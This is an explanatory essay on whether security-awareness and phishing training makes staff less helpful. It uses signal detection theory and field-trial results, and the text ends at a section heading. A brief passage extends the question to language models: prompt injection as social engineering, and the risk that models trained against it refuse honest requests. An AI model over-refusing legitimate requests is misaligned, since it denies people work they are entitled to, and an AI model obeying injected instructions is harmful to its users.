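# Does training against social engineering make people less helpful, and what does the answer imply for AI?

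## What social engineering training is and how it could make people less helpful

Social engineering is obtaining access, money or information by deceiving or persuading a person instead of breaking a technical defence. An attacker might phone an employee and pose as the IT department, or send an email that looks like a supplier's invoice. Many organisations train their staff to resist such attacks. But most requests employees receive are genuine, and employees who learn to be wary of attackers may also become less helpful to colleagues, customers and suppliers.

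Jan-Willem Bullée, who studied social engineering at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, describes an experiment in an article for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. Strangers visited employees in their offices and asked for their electronic keys. Suppose a visitor says the key needs an update and promises to bring it back in ten minutes. Handing it over helps a colleague do a job if the visitor really is a technician, but gives a thief free access to the office if the visitor is lying. Unless the employee stops to check, the evidence is the same in both cases.

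Bullée attributes the success of such attacks to rules of thumb that serve people well in most situations. One is reciprocity, where someone who has received a favour feels obliged to return it. This is why restaurant guests may tip more after getting a mint with the bill. A caller who warns an employee about a threat to their computer seems to have done them a favour, and can then ask for something in return. Ordinary cooperation at work depends on the same habit, so training that weakened it would affect colleagues as well as attackers.

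### Phishing and pretexting

The entry *social engineering* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives several definitions. The narrow ones cover only tricking someone into revealing information, such as a password, while a wider one also includes unauthorised access and fraud. Only the wider definition covers the key experiment, because the visitor wants an object and the access that comes with it.

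Phishing is social engineering by a message that pretends to come from a trusted sender, usually a business or reputable person, according to NIST. The sender may want the recipient to disclose a password or a confidential document, transfer money, switch off a security measure, follow a link to a fraudulent website or open a dangerous attachment, according to *Analysing Simulated Phishing Campaigns for Staff* by Volkamer, Sasse and Boehm. Some attackers send one message to as many people as they can reach. Others first collect information about a particular organisation or person and tailor a message to it, which is called spear phishing.

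Pretexting is social engineering that uses a false role or story, often in person or by telephone. *Social Engineering (security)*, from the engineers' association IEEE, gives the examples of someone posing as a support technician or an auditor. *Avoiding Social Engineering and Phishing Attacks*, an advice page from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, adds the new employee, the repair person and the researcher. It also notes that an attacker may piece together small answers from several people, using what one person has revealed to sound credible to the next. *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, includes a full script. The caller tells an employee that their computer is sending out spam, says that there is nothing to be ashamed of, mentions having helped three other people that morning, and offers to solve the problem together in two or three minutes.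 The employee then only has to download and run a program.

A real and considerate technician could say nearly everything in that script. Phishing messages overlap with honest ones in the same way. Volkamer and colleagues point out that honest senders use time pressure, threats and promises just as attackers do, and that honest emails contain spelling mistakes too. An attacker can copy the text of a large company's real message, or write from a colleague's stolen account and refer to an earlier exchange. Training can teach people to notice a false web address, but the most careful attacks may contain little to notice. Against those, training may mostly make people more cautious in general, which also affects honest senders. Training could change either of two things that psychologists distinguish: discrimination, the ability to tell attacks from honest messages, and the criterion, the amount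 of evidence a person needs before calling something an attack.

### How organisations train staff

The annual awareness course is the most general kind of training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes the one at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. New employees take it within a few weeks of joining, and the personnel system assigns it again a year after they finish. It consists of online videos and quizzes on several topics, including phishing. Organisations run such courses partly to encourage safer behaviour and partly to satisfy regulators and insurers.

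Embedded training teaches people at the moment they make a mistake. The organisation sends its own staff fake attack emails, a practice known as simulated phishing, and anyone who clicks on the link lands on a page that explains the exercise and how to avoid the mistake next time. People who do not click see no lesson. According to Volkamer and colleagues, the reasoning is that people who have just found out that they are vulnerable will pay more attention. The lesson can take many forms. At UC San Diego Health, some employees saw a fixed page of tips while others worked through questions and answers, and each format had a general version and one based on the email that had fooled the employee. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) adds that many organisations attach consequences to these tests, or at least threaten to.

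Simpler methods, such as emailing staff a security notice or posting articles and cartoons for them to read, need no deception. *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023) compared three fairly typical campaigns: a circular email that listed five main characteristics of phishing emails and referred to a handout, an online quiz, and a live online lesson. The lesson covered the damage phishing does, an earlier simulated attack, and how staff should react to a suspicious email. Kumaraguru (2008), in *Lessons From a Real World Evaluation of Anti Phishing Training*, suggests that classroom teaching may work better because employees have to set time aside for it, but this also makes it expensive in a large company, while cheap online material often goes unread.

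Games let people practise without risk. *Serious Games for Cyber Security Education* (2016) describes a test of how well people tell real websites from fake ones. Participants judged websites before and after spending fifteen minutes playing an anti-phishing game, reading a tutorial based on it, or reading existing online material. *Phishing attacks*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, offers another exercise as an alternative to simulated phishing, in which employees learn how the persuasion works by writing their own phishing emails.

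Training against pretexting is usually a briefing or a leaflet. Bullée and colleagues gave university staff a leaflet on how scammers operate, how to detect them and what to do, and a card holder that read "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents." CISA advises people to be suspicious of unsolicited calls and visits from anyone asking about employees or internal matters, and to check the person's identity with the company they claim to represent. It also advises against giving out information about the organisation unless certain that the person is authorised to have it.

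These methods would affect honest requests differently if people followed them exactly. A player who has learned to read web addresses has no new reason to doubt a colleague at the door, but an employee who verifies all requests will also verify the honest ones, which are the large majority.

### Four meanings of "less helpful"

In the simplest sense, people become less helpful when they raise more false alarms, mistaking honest emails for attacks and deleting, reporting or ignoring them. Volkamer and colleagues describe the consequences for a business, including unpaid invoices, ignored job applications and unanswered customers. They add that outside firms that write to staff on an employer's behalf, such as travel or survey companies, already struggle to get replies in many organisations. Researchers can measure false alarms by giving participants a mixture of honest messages and attacks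 and calculating the share of honest ones they call attacks. This is harder in a real workplace, where a security team can count the honest emails that staff report, but deleting an email produces no report. A better field test would send trained and untrained employees honest requests that call for a definite response, and compare how many in each group respond.

People might also refuse honest requests made in person or by telephone. These refusals are false alarms in the broad sense, but they need separate evidence because the situation is different. A visitor can answer questions and show a badge, and most people find it awkward to turn someone away face to face. An employee may also refuse without suspecting anything, because a rule forbids the favour. To measure refusals, a researcher would send people with real errands, such as a technician with a valid work order, to trained and untrained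 staff and count how many get what they came for. An experiment that sends only impostors measures susceptibility, the probability that a person does what an attacker wants, and cannot show how the same employees would have treated the technician. The count should also separate outright refusal from checking first and then helping, which is what most trainers recommend.

Training could also make people less helpful by slowing their work, because checking messages takes time. Volkamer and colleagues mention a campaign at a British bank that told people to "take 5" minutes before acting on a message. An employee who receives sixty emails a day would spend five hours on that. The NCSC makes the same objection in its guidance, that examining every email closely would not leave enough hours for work. *To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources* (Brunken, Buckmann and colleagues, 2023) quotes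 an older calculation by the security researcher Cormac Herley that if users spent even one minute a day reading web addresses, their time would cost about a hundred times as much as all phishing losses. On those figures, the daily check would have to take less than a second to pay for itself, even if it stopped every attack. Brunken and colleagues accept that the threat has changed since then, so the ratio may no longer hold, though the method of comparison does.

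The delay also affects other people. Senders have to answer calls from recipients checking whether they wrote a message, and staff who report a doubtful email wait to hear whether it is safe before acting on it. Brunken and colleagues followed a company of more than 30,000 employees that had abandoned an earlier trial of simulated phishing because reports and queries overwhelmed its service desk. Useful measures are the time between receiving an honest request and completing it, the number of confirmation calls, and the length of the help desk queue.

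Finally, training could lower trust in colleagues and in the organisation, depending more on how it is taught than on what it teaches. Simulated phishing means that one department attacks the others, as Volkamer and colleagues put it, sometimes under the name of the chief executive or the head of personnel. An employee who receives an odd message from a colleague may then wonder whether it is honest, a test or a real attack. The NCSC guidance warns that simulations erode trust between employees and security staff, and that people who fear for their jobs will not report their mistakes. A leaflet carries little or no such risk. The warnings about simulations rest partly on argument, and a review of simulated phishing from CREST notes that researchers have not directly tested some of them. To test them, researchers would need to give employees questionnaires before and after a campaign, with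 separate questions about colleagues, managers and the security team, and include a comparison group that received no simulated attacks. They could also record whether employees report having clicked on something.

These losses can occur separately. An employee who phones to confirm every request before helping is slow but refuses nobody, while deleting every doubtful email takes no extra time but raises many false alarms. An employer may also consider some losses acceptable. A bank, for example, may well want its staff to turn away an honest visitor who cannot prove who he is. But an organisation can only decide whether to accept such a loss if somebody has measured it.

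### What a click rate leaves out

Organisations seldom measure any of this. The usual figure is the click rate, the share of recipients who click on the link in a simulated attack. *Don't Take the Bait* (2017), a booklet from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) and the University of Bath, adds the number of people who enter their password and the number who report the email. All three measure only how people respond to attacks. A simulated campaign contains no honest messages, so it cannot measure false alarms, and an employee who deleted every email unread would have a click rate of zero. Volkamer and colleagues give the example of a campaign after which staff detect all phishing but also delete half of all honest messages, and they conclude that an evaluation has to count false alarms too.

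The click rate on test emails doesn't measure how much honest mail people ignore. In an invented example, two departments have a hundred employees each, and after training the number who click on the monthly test email falls from ten to five in both. People in one department answer honest mail as before, while each person in the other now ignores one honest message a week, or about four hundred a month across the department.

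The click rate doesn't measure the other three meanings either. It involves no visitor or caller, and it is the same whether an employee dismissed the email in two seconds or studied it for five minutes. Low trust can even raise it, because some employees, according to Volkamer and colleagues, click on every link to protest being tricked. The click rate is also an imperfect measure of susceptibility, because people who did not click may have been on holiday, or a colleague may have warned them. It also depends on how convincing the test email was, and an NCSC researcher quoted in ITPro's *Businesses are too often 'seduced' by the attractive lure of phishing tests* cautions that a large improvement may only mean that the emails were too obvious.

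Research has had a similar gap. Brunken and colleagues cite a review of anti-phishing studies that found many attempts to test whether training makes people less susceptible to phishing, but little information on how it changes their behaviour towards honest emails.

### The same question for language models

The question arises for language models because developers train them to be helpful while attackers try to talk them into doing harm. Some attackers do this in conversation, and others use prompt injection, planting instructions in content that an AI system reads. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes prompt injection as a type of social engineering, and the company trains its models to recognise and ignore it. A model trained this way might also refuse, or fail to act on, honest requests.

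## Telling attacks from honest requests, and being more cautious

Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure how well people tell attacks from honest requests (discrimination) separately from how readily they reject messages (the criterion), but only if they count the honest messages people reject as well as the attacks they stop. Psychologists first applied the theory to perception, such as hearing a tone against background noise, and later to medical diagnosis, lie detection and jury decisions.

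### Four outcomes and two measures

A message is either an attack or honest, and the recipient either rejects it as an attack or accepts it. Rejecting an attack is a hit, and accepting one is a miss. Rejecting an honest message is a false alarm, and accepting one is a correct acceptance. The hit rate, H, is the share of attacks the recipient rejects, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of honest messages the recipient rejects. The miss rate is then 1 − H, and the correct acceptance rate is 1 − F.

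In signal detection theory, each message gives the recipient some amount of evidence that it is an attack. Attacks give more on average, but an honest supplier may write from an odd address, and a good forgery may look ordinary. A graph of how often each amount of evidence occurs would therefore show two overlapping bell curves, one for honest messages and one for attacks. The recipient rejects any message whose evidence exceeds the criterion. Lowering the criterion stops more attacks (raising H) but also rejects more honest messages (raising F). *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that H can rise while F falls only if the two curves overlap less.

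Instructions about what counts as reasonable doubt change how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. Similarly, warning staff that attackers are everywhere could make them more likely to refuse requests without making them better at telling attacks from honest requests.

The measure of discrimination is d′ (read "d prime"), and the measure of where someone sets the criterion is c. A teaching note from the University of Birmingham gives the usual formula for d′, and the formula for c has the same ingredients:

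d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a bell curve below which that proportion of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) from the average. Half the curve lies below the average, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the average, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1.

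The formulas follow from the two curves. F is the share of the honest curve above the criterion, so the criterion lies −z(F) standard deviations above the average honest message. It likewise lies z(H) standard deviations below the average attack. These distances add up to d′, the gap between the two averages. A person with a d′ of 0 cannot tell attacks from honest messages. The value of c is the distance from the midpoint between the averages to the criterion. People lean towards accepting messages when c is positive and towards rejecting them when it is negative.

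### A worked example

Before training, a hypothetical employee rejects 60% of attacks and 20% of honest messages. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, d′ is 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1, and c is −½(0.25 − 0.84), or about 0.29. The employer can choose a course that only makes people more cautious or one that makes them better at recognising attacks. The table shows the results if the employee receives 1,000 messages, 10 of them attacks.

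| | Before training | After the caution course | After the recognition course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (H) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False alarm rate (F) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.29 | −0.29 | 0 |
| Attacks stopped, out of 10 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Honest messages rejected, out of 990 | 198 | 396 | 198 |

Both courses stop two more attacks, and a simulated phishing campaign would rate them equally. But the caution course also makes the employee reject 198 more honest messages. (The recognition course changes c as well, although F stays the same, because the average attack is now further from the average honest message and the midpoint has moved with it.)

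The percentage of correct answers is a poor substitute for these measures. In a test with equal numbers of attacks and honest messages, it equals 50% plus half the difference between H and F. The employee would score 70% both before training and after the caution course, despite having become more cautious. In the inbox with 10 attacks, the same course would lower the score from about 80% to 60%. An employee who accepted everything in that inbox would score 99% while stopping no attacks.

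### When more caution is worth the cost

The caution course adds 99 false alarms for each extra attack it stops, so it is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more than 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. If each false alarm wastes ten minutes, for example, a missed attack has to do more harm than losing sixteen and a half hours of work. A stolen password that lets an attacker into the payroll system could easily do that much harm, but a click on a link that the company's software blocks would not.

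The same reasoning gives a rule for the best criterion. The likelihood ratio of a message is how many times more often its particular evidence occurs among attacks than among honest messages. If p is the base rate, the share of all messages that are attacks, then the odds that this message is an attack are the likelihood ratio multiplied by p/(1 − p). Rejecting it is the cheaper choice when these odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. A person should therefore treat a message as an attack when:

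likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of false alarm / cost of miss]

With 10 attacks in 1,000 messages, (1 − p)/p is 99. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the employee should reject a message only when the evidence in it is more than 99 times as common among attacks as among honest messages. If a miss does 99 times as much harm, the employee should reject any message that looks even slightly more like an attack than an honest message. When attacks are rarer, the employee needs stronger evidence to reject a message. *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)* (Hakim, Ebner and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that 1 in every 392 emails is phishing. At that rate, the caution course would be worthwhile only if a miss did more than 391 times as much harm as a false alarm.

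Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, observe that researchers have mostly studied two kinds of uncertainty separately. Signal detection studies focus on uncertainty about what something is, and economic studies on what a choice will lead to. An employee with a doubtful invoice faces both, and seldom knows how often such invoices are fraudulent or what each kind of mistake would cost.

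When discrimination is poor, the best criterion can be extreme. Suppose the invented employee keeps a d′ of 1.1 and 1% of messages are attacks. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the employee should follow the rule and reject about 94% of honest messages. If a miss is only 10 times as harmful, the employee should accept almost every message, which stops only about 6% of attacks. An employer who finds neither result acceptable has to improve discrimination or reduce the harm from mistakes, for example by having the employee check with the sender before deciding.

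A course can therefore be right to aim for more caution, even if false alarms rise. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, reached a similar conclusion by simulating the costs and benefits of reducing phishing risk. The most vulnerable users in their model were both less cautious and less able to tell phishing from honest emails. Making users more cautious had a greater net benefit than making them better at telling the two apart. This result depends on the costs assumed in the model, and an organisation that loses a customer with every ignored email might get the opposite result.

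### How well people do without training

Hakim and colleagues asked 97 undergraduates at the University of Arizona to rate 160 emails on a four-point scale from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious". Half the emails were phishing and half were honest. Each half contained 40 real emails and 40 that researchers had written. The researchers created their honest emails by taking phishing emails from an earlier experiment, correcting the grammar and softening the aggressive tone.

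The students classified 62% of the emails correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. The test had equal numbers of phishing and honest emails, so they rejected phishing emails only about 24 percentage points more often than honest ones. They also leaned towards suspicion overall. The honest email that worried them most had an average rating of 3.26, well above the 2.79 of the average phishing email. Ratings also depended slightly on the previous email, so a person's criterion may shift a little from one message to the next. An email seemed safer after a suspicious one, though students who had just given a high rating tended to give another.

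In a similar task in *Email fraud* (Jones, Towse and colleagues, 2019), participants answered 68% of the questions correctly on average, and none got every question right. People do worse when the attacker has tailored the message. Participants using a simulated inbox in *Signal Detection Theory (SDT) Is Effective for Modeling User Behavior* (2018) identified only 40% of spear-phishing emails.

Honest senders whose emails resemble phishing suffer most from false alarms. The students in Arizona rated the honest emails adapted from phishing as more suspicious than the real honest ones. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), which tested people on artificial company emails, counted the features in each email that people associate with phishing. With each additional feature in an honest email, the odds that a participant would classify it correctly fell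 by about 32%.

Someone who falls for few attacks may also reject many honest emails. Kleitman and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, asked 150 psychology students at the University of Sydney to filter 20 phishing and 20 honest emails for a fictional doctoral student. Nearly all the emails were real messages with altered names and addresses. Participants could keep an email, trash it or look for more information.

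| | Trashed | Kept | Looked for more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 66% | 26% | 8% |
| Honest emails | 22% | 71% | 7% |

If trashing counts as rejection, these averages give a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about 0.2, close to the invented employee's values before training. The researchers themselves counted looking for more information as correct for both kinds of email, because they considered it the right thing to do in real life. By that measure, participants handled 74% of phishing emails and 78% of honest ones correctly.

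Participants' accuracy on phishing emails correlated at −0.29 with their accuracy on honest ones. Differences in people's ability to tell the two apart would push this correlation up, and differences in caution would push it down, so a weak negative correlation suggests that people differ in both, with caution making somewhat more difference. Kleitman and colleagues also found that answers to different phishing emails were correlated, as were answers to different honest emails, but that there was little connection between the two groups. They therefore treat susceptibility and false alarms as separate tendencies.

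Some abilities seem to help people identify both phishing and honest emails. Participants who scored higher on a test of verbal analogies, a measure of intelligence, did better on both. Those who could define phishing accurately did better on phishing but had no clear advantage on honest emails. These correlations were small, and they cannot show what effect teaching everyone the definition would have.

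### Judging a message and acting on it

People may think an email is honest and still leave it alone, or doubt it and click anyway. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2016) reports two online experiments that measured judgement and action separately. Participants read emails addressed to a fictional office worker. In the detection task, they said whether each email was phishing. In the behaviour task, they said what they would do with it, such as click the link, reply or delete it. In the first experiment, 152 people did both tasks in varying order, and the researchers told only some of them what share of the emails was phishing. In the second, each person did only one task.

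According to *Gone phishin'* (2016), a Carnegie Mellon University news release about the study, participants read some information about phishing and then judged 38 emails, half of them phishing. They identified just over half of the phishing emails, but avoided clicking about three-quarters of the phishing links. Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis concluded that people acted cautiously but remained vulnerable because their ability to detect phishing was limited. Some participants caught most of the attacks only because they were, as Canfield said in the release, "biased to think everything was a phishing attack".

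So a test that measures only people's judgements may overestimate how many attacks would succeed. It may also underestimate how many honest emails go unanswered, if the same caution keeps people from clicking honest links. *Falling for Phishing* (2021) likewise found that people's responses could differ from their judgements, and that some people used unsafe methods to check whether an email was real.

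The experiments also suggest what might change a person's criterion. Participants who expected worse consequences from a mistake were less willing to treat emails as honest, and those who were more confident were more willing. More confident participants also showed better discrimination, so training that undermined people's confidence would not necessarily make them better judges. These are correlations between people, so a course that stressed the consequences might not make people more cautious.

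### Limits of laboratory scores

Attacks are far more common in these tests than in an ordinary inbox. Hakim and colleagues, Kleitman and colleagues, and Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis all used equal numbers of phishing and honest emails. This is practical, because at a rate of 1 in 392 a participant would have to read 7,840 emails to see 20 attacks. But the proportion of attacks affects how cautious people should be. If rejecting an honest email is as bad as accepting an attack, the best rule in such a test is to reject any email that looks more like an attack than an honest message. That rule would be much too strict for ordinary mail.

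Research on visual search suggests that people adjust to how often targets appear. Baggage screeners and radiologists look for things that occur in well under 1% of cases, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines studies of the shifts in criterion that accompany this effect. If email works similarly, both hits and false alarms should be less common at work than in the laboratory. Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis found that telling participants the base rate made no difference, but half the emails were phishing whether or not participants were told.

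Participants also know that they should look for attacks. One study concluded that people assume an email is fake when in doubt. An early paper on *ethical phishing* experiments objected that the study showed only that people are suspicious when they know somebody is testing them. Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis encountered the same suspicion. To check that participants were paying attention, they included an email that asked them to answer that it was not phishing, and many called it phishing.

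The 22% of honest emails that participants trashed in Sydney is not an estimate of what happens at work. At that rate, an employee who receives sixty honest emails a day would throw away thirteen, and colleagues would soon notice. Comparing trained and untrained people on the same test is more informative, because both groups face the same artificial conditions.

Attempts to connect test scores with real behaviour have had mixed results. Researchers had previously sent 84 of the phishing emails in the Arizona test to 158 people who did not know they were in a phishing study. The emails those people clicked on more often looked less suspicious to the students, but the correlation was only −0.22. Because the two studies used different people, this result is about which emails are convincing, and cannot show whether students with high scores are safer. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017),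 in *Replication*, came closer to testing that by studying people who had let researchers monitor their home computers. The participants' detection scores were similar to those in the earlier experiments, but were unrelated to whether their computers held malicious software or files. However, around nine in ten of the computers held malicious files, so there was little difference between people for a score to predict.

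Stanislaw and Todorov note that d′ is independent of the criterion only if the curves for attacks and honest messages are both bell-shaped and equally wide. If attacks vary more than honest messages, for example by ranging from crude scams to careful forgeries, a course that only adds caution could appear to change discrimination. *Signal Detection Theory (SDT) Is Effective for Modeling User Behavior* tested the equal-width assumption for phishing and found that it worked well enough to monitor the effects of training. The spear-phishing emails in that study were closer on average to honest messages than ordinary phishing was, but no more variable.

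## How much training lowers susceptibility to phishing

Field trials avoid many of the problems with laboratory scores, because employees find the simulated attacks among their ordinary mail and don't know when to expect them. These trials measure how far training reduces susceptibility, and they give indirect evidence of its effect on honest mail. Training that makes people much more cautious should sharply cut clicks on attacks, so if clicks barely fall, caution has probably not risen much.

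### The trial at UC San Diego Health

Ho and colleagues report one of the largest trials. Between January and October 2023, UC San Diego Health sent 19,789 employees a simulated phishing email in each of eight months, using ten different emails. It randomly assigned the employees to five groups of just under 4,000. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked on the link saw a lesson, in a different format for each group. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw only an error page. The order of the emails varied within every group, so the researchers could compare how people with and without lessons responded to the same email.

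The choice of email made an enormous difference. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. The lessons made much less difference, as the click rates for seven of the ten emails show:

| Subject of the email | Control group | Four lesson groups |
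|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.7% to 7.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9% to 27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

Across all ten emails, the average click rate was about 13.8% in the control group and 12.0% in the lesson groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. After adjusting for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues found that the lessons reduced the odds of clicking (clicks per non-click) by 9.5%, with a margin of error from 5% to 14%. The reduction is therefore probably real, and it may understate the effect of seeing a lesson, because many people in the lesson groups had not yet clicked and so had not seen one.

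Signal detection theory can give a rough estimate of how such a gain could affect honest mail. Suppose that not clicking counts as rejecting an email, and that the whole gain came from extra caution. Employees rejected about 88% of attacks, up from 86%, which corresponds to a criterion shift of roughly 0.08 standard deviations. The same shift would raise the share of honest emails they rejected from 5% to about 6%, or from 20% to about 22%. The increase would be smaller if some of the gain came from better recognition of attacks.

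This estimate covers only the effect of the lessons. The control group also took the annual course and knew that the organisation sent fake attacks, so any general wariness these caused would be the same in every group. The trial also cannot confirm the estimate, because it did not record responses to legitimate emails. The organisation logged whether people opened the simulated emails, clicked on them and finished the lessons, and Ho and colleagues did not study which emails employees reported.

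### The annual course and the unread lessons

Ho and colleagues found no sign that the annual course helped. Everyone had to take it, so there was no untrained group, and the study instead compared employees by how long ago they had taken it. If the course helped and its effect faded, people who had just taken it should have clicked less than people who had taken it many months before. Instead, the odds of clicking were 0.2% lower for every 30 days since the course (an odds ratio of 0.998), a tiny difference in the opposite direction that could easily be chance. Employees who were overdue for the course also clicked about as often as those who had finished it in the past month. A benefit that lasted more than a year without fading would produce the same pattern, but studies of how quickly people forget such training make that unlikely.

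The lessons that followed a click had little chance to work, because few people read them. Over half the visits to a lesson page ended within ten seconds, and more than three-quarters within a minute. Employees finished only 24% of lessons. They finished first lessons about as often as later ones, so fatigue alone doesn't explain the low completion rate.

Employees who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who saw one but didn't finish it. However, employees chose whether to finish, and people who take security seriously may be both more likely to finish a lesson and less likely to click. Ho and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation, which is that employees who finished a fixed page of tips did no better than those who closed it, although the same kind of people should have finished both. But finishing the fixed page took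 only a click, while finishing an interactive lesson meant answering every question. The people who finished interactive lessons may therefore have been more conscientious, and the researchers accept that selection could explain the result.

### Trials in other organisations

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found that lessons made people slightly more susceptible to phishing. Over 15 months, a large company sent eight simulated attacks to 14,733 employees. If employees in one half did something dangerous, such as entering a password, they saw a lesson that they didn't have to read. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 in the other half, and took 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155.

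The researchers suspect the page gave people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the page said seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 employees who received the questionnaire completed it, so this evidence is weak. If the explanation is right, the lesson made people less cautious and may have made them more willing to respond to legitimate emails. Staff reported 3,531 legitimate emails as suspicious during the trial, but the researchers did not compare how often trained and untrained employees did this.

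A warning banner above the simulated attacks worked far better than the lesson. Employees who saw no banner clicked 3,964 times, while a group of the same size that saw a short banner clicked 1,427 times. The company put these banners only on simulated attacks, so the trial could not measure how often people would ignore legitimate emails that a filter flagged by mistake.

The follow-up study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tested whether the content of a lesson matters. A company sent 4,554 employees three simulated attacks over six weeks. Some of those who entered their login details saw a lesson at once. Others instead received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. A control group received neither. Among people who had failed at least once and could still fail again, 7.9% of the control group (only ten people)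 fell for all three attacks, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the lesson (one person) and 1.5% of those who received the warning (two people). Those who received the warning clicked on fewer links than those who saw the lesson.

The researchers concluded that the benefit came from the reminder, not the lesson's content. The warning also contained a threat, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the reminder from that of the threat. An email with no advice on recognising attacks can work only by making people more careful. They may read more closely, which would also help them with legitimate mail, or they may just reject more of it.

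*Going Spear Phishing* (Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2014) reports an earlier trial that also compared a lesson with a bare notice. Over about seven months, 1,359 employees of an organisation in Washington, DC, received three simulated phishing emails. Among those who clicked on the first email, 34% of the people then shown a lesson clicked on the second, compared with 36% of the people shown only a notice about their mistake. Only 173 people saw the notice, too few to rule out that the lesson lowered the click rate by as much as ten percentage points more than the notice did.

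About 22% of the employees clicked on none of the three emails. Most of those the researchers interviewed did not remember the emails, and had probably deleted them unread or never clicked links in any email. The first email asked people to acknowledge a change to their timecard, and most of the non-clickers who remembered it had gone to the timecard website themselves to check. If such a request were honest, only the people who check would answer it.

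Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, avoided the problem of unread lessons. An American financial technology company randomly assigned employees to a video course with a quiz, the same course with interactive exercises, or no training until the trial was over. The 12,511 people who completed the trial each received one simulated attack. Among trained employees, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of untrained ones. But only 462 people were left untrained, so the true effect of training could be anything from lowering the click rate by about two percentage points to raising it by more than three. The title is therefore too strong, since the result is compatible with the small gain at UC San Diego Health.

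The comparison between the two courses is more precise, because about 6,000 people took each. Of those who only watched the videos, 10.6% clicked, compared with 10.4% of those who also did the exercises. If completing interactive training lowered the odds of clicking by 19%, about 8.8% of the second group should have clicked. This makes it more likely that selection explains the result at UC San Diego Health, although the company's employees did the exercises before making any mistake rather than straight after one.

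Training may have helped more against convincing attacks. Click rates rose from 7.0% for the easiest emails to 15.0% for the hardest. The effect of training was nine to ten percentage points more favourable on the hardest emails than on the easiest, partly because trained employees seemed to click on easy emails more often than untrained employees did. This result needs repeating because there were so few untrained people at each level of difficulty.

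| Trial | Measure | Without a lesson | With a lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Clicks, average of ten emails | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Lain and colleagues | Clicks, all emails | about 5.2% | about 6.1% |
| Caputo and colleagues | Clicks on the second email by people who clicked on the first | 36% | 34% |
| Rozema and Davis | Clicks on a single email | 9.8% | 10.5% |

### Repeated and compulsory lessons

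The best evidence for training comes from employers who repeat it and make it compulsory. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies in one European group through 2024. Each person received up to ten simulated attacks, and anyone who failed had to finish a short lesson before going back to work. The attacks' success rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months. That is more than twice the gain at UC San Diego Health.

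Every employee was in the programme, so nobody knows how far the rate would have fallen without it. The emails also changed during the year, and their success rates ranged from zero to 36%. At UC San Diego Health, the click rate would have fallen from 31% to 2% even in the control group if a campaign had begun with the vacation email and ended with the password email.

Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who failed once did not fail again. Most of them would probably have avoided a second failure without learning anything, because attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time overall. At that rate, 77% of people would get through five more emails safely.

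New employees provide somewhat better evidence. During hiring periods, they made up less than 10% of the workforce but were the victims of about 25% of the successful attacks. Experienced colleagues were working there in the same months, so a gradual change in the emails cannot easily explain the gap. But newcomers are also less familiar with their company's real mail, which may matter as much as training.

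Emails that appealed to altruism were the most likely to succeed, although the correlation was only 0.07. The most successful one looked like a notice that someone had mentioned the recipient in Jira, a program for tracking tasks. Urgency and authority made no measurable difference. The pattern was inconsistent, since an email with the subject "Can you assist me with this?" fooled only 0.8% of recipients. Tóth and colleagues recommend teaching staff about attacks that exploit trust and helpfulness. Such training could also change how employees respond to honest requests for help, but the study did not measure this.

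### Why people who see a lesson click again

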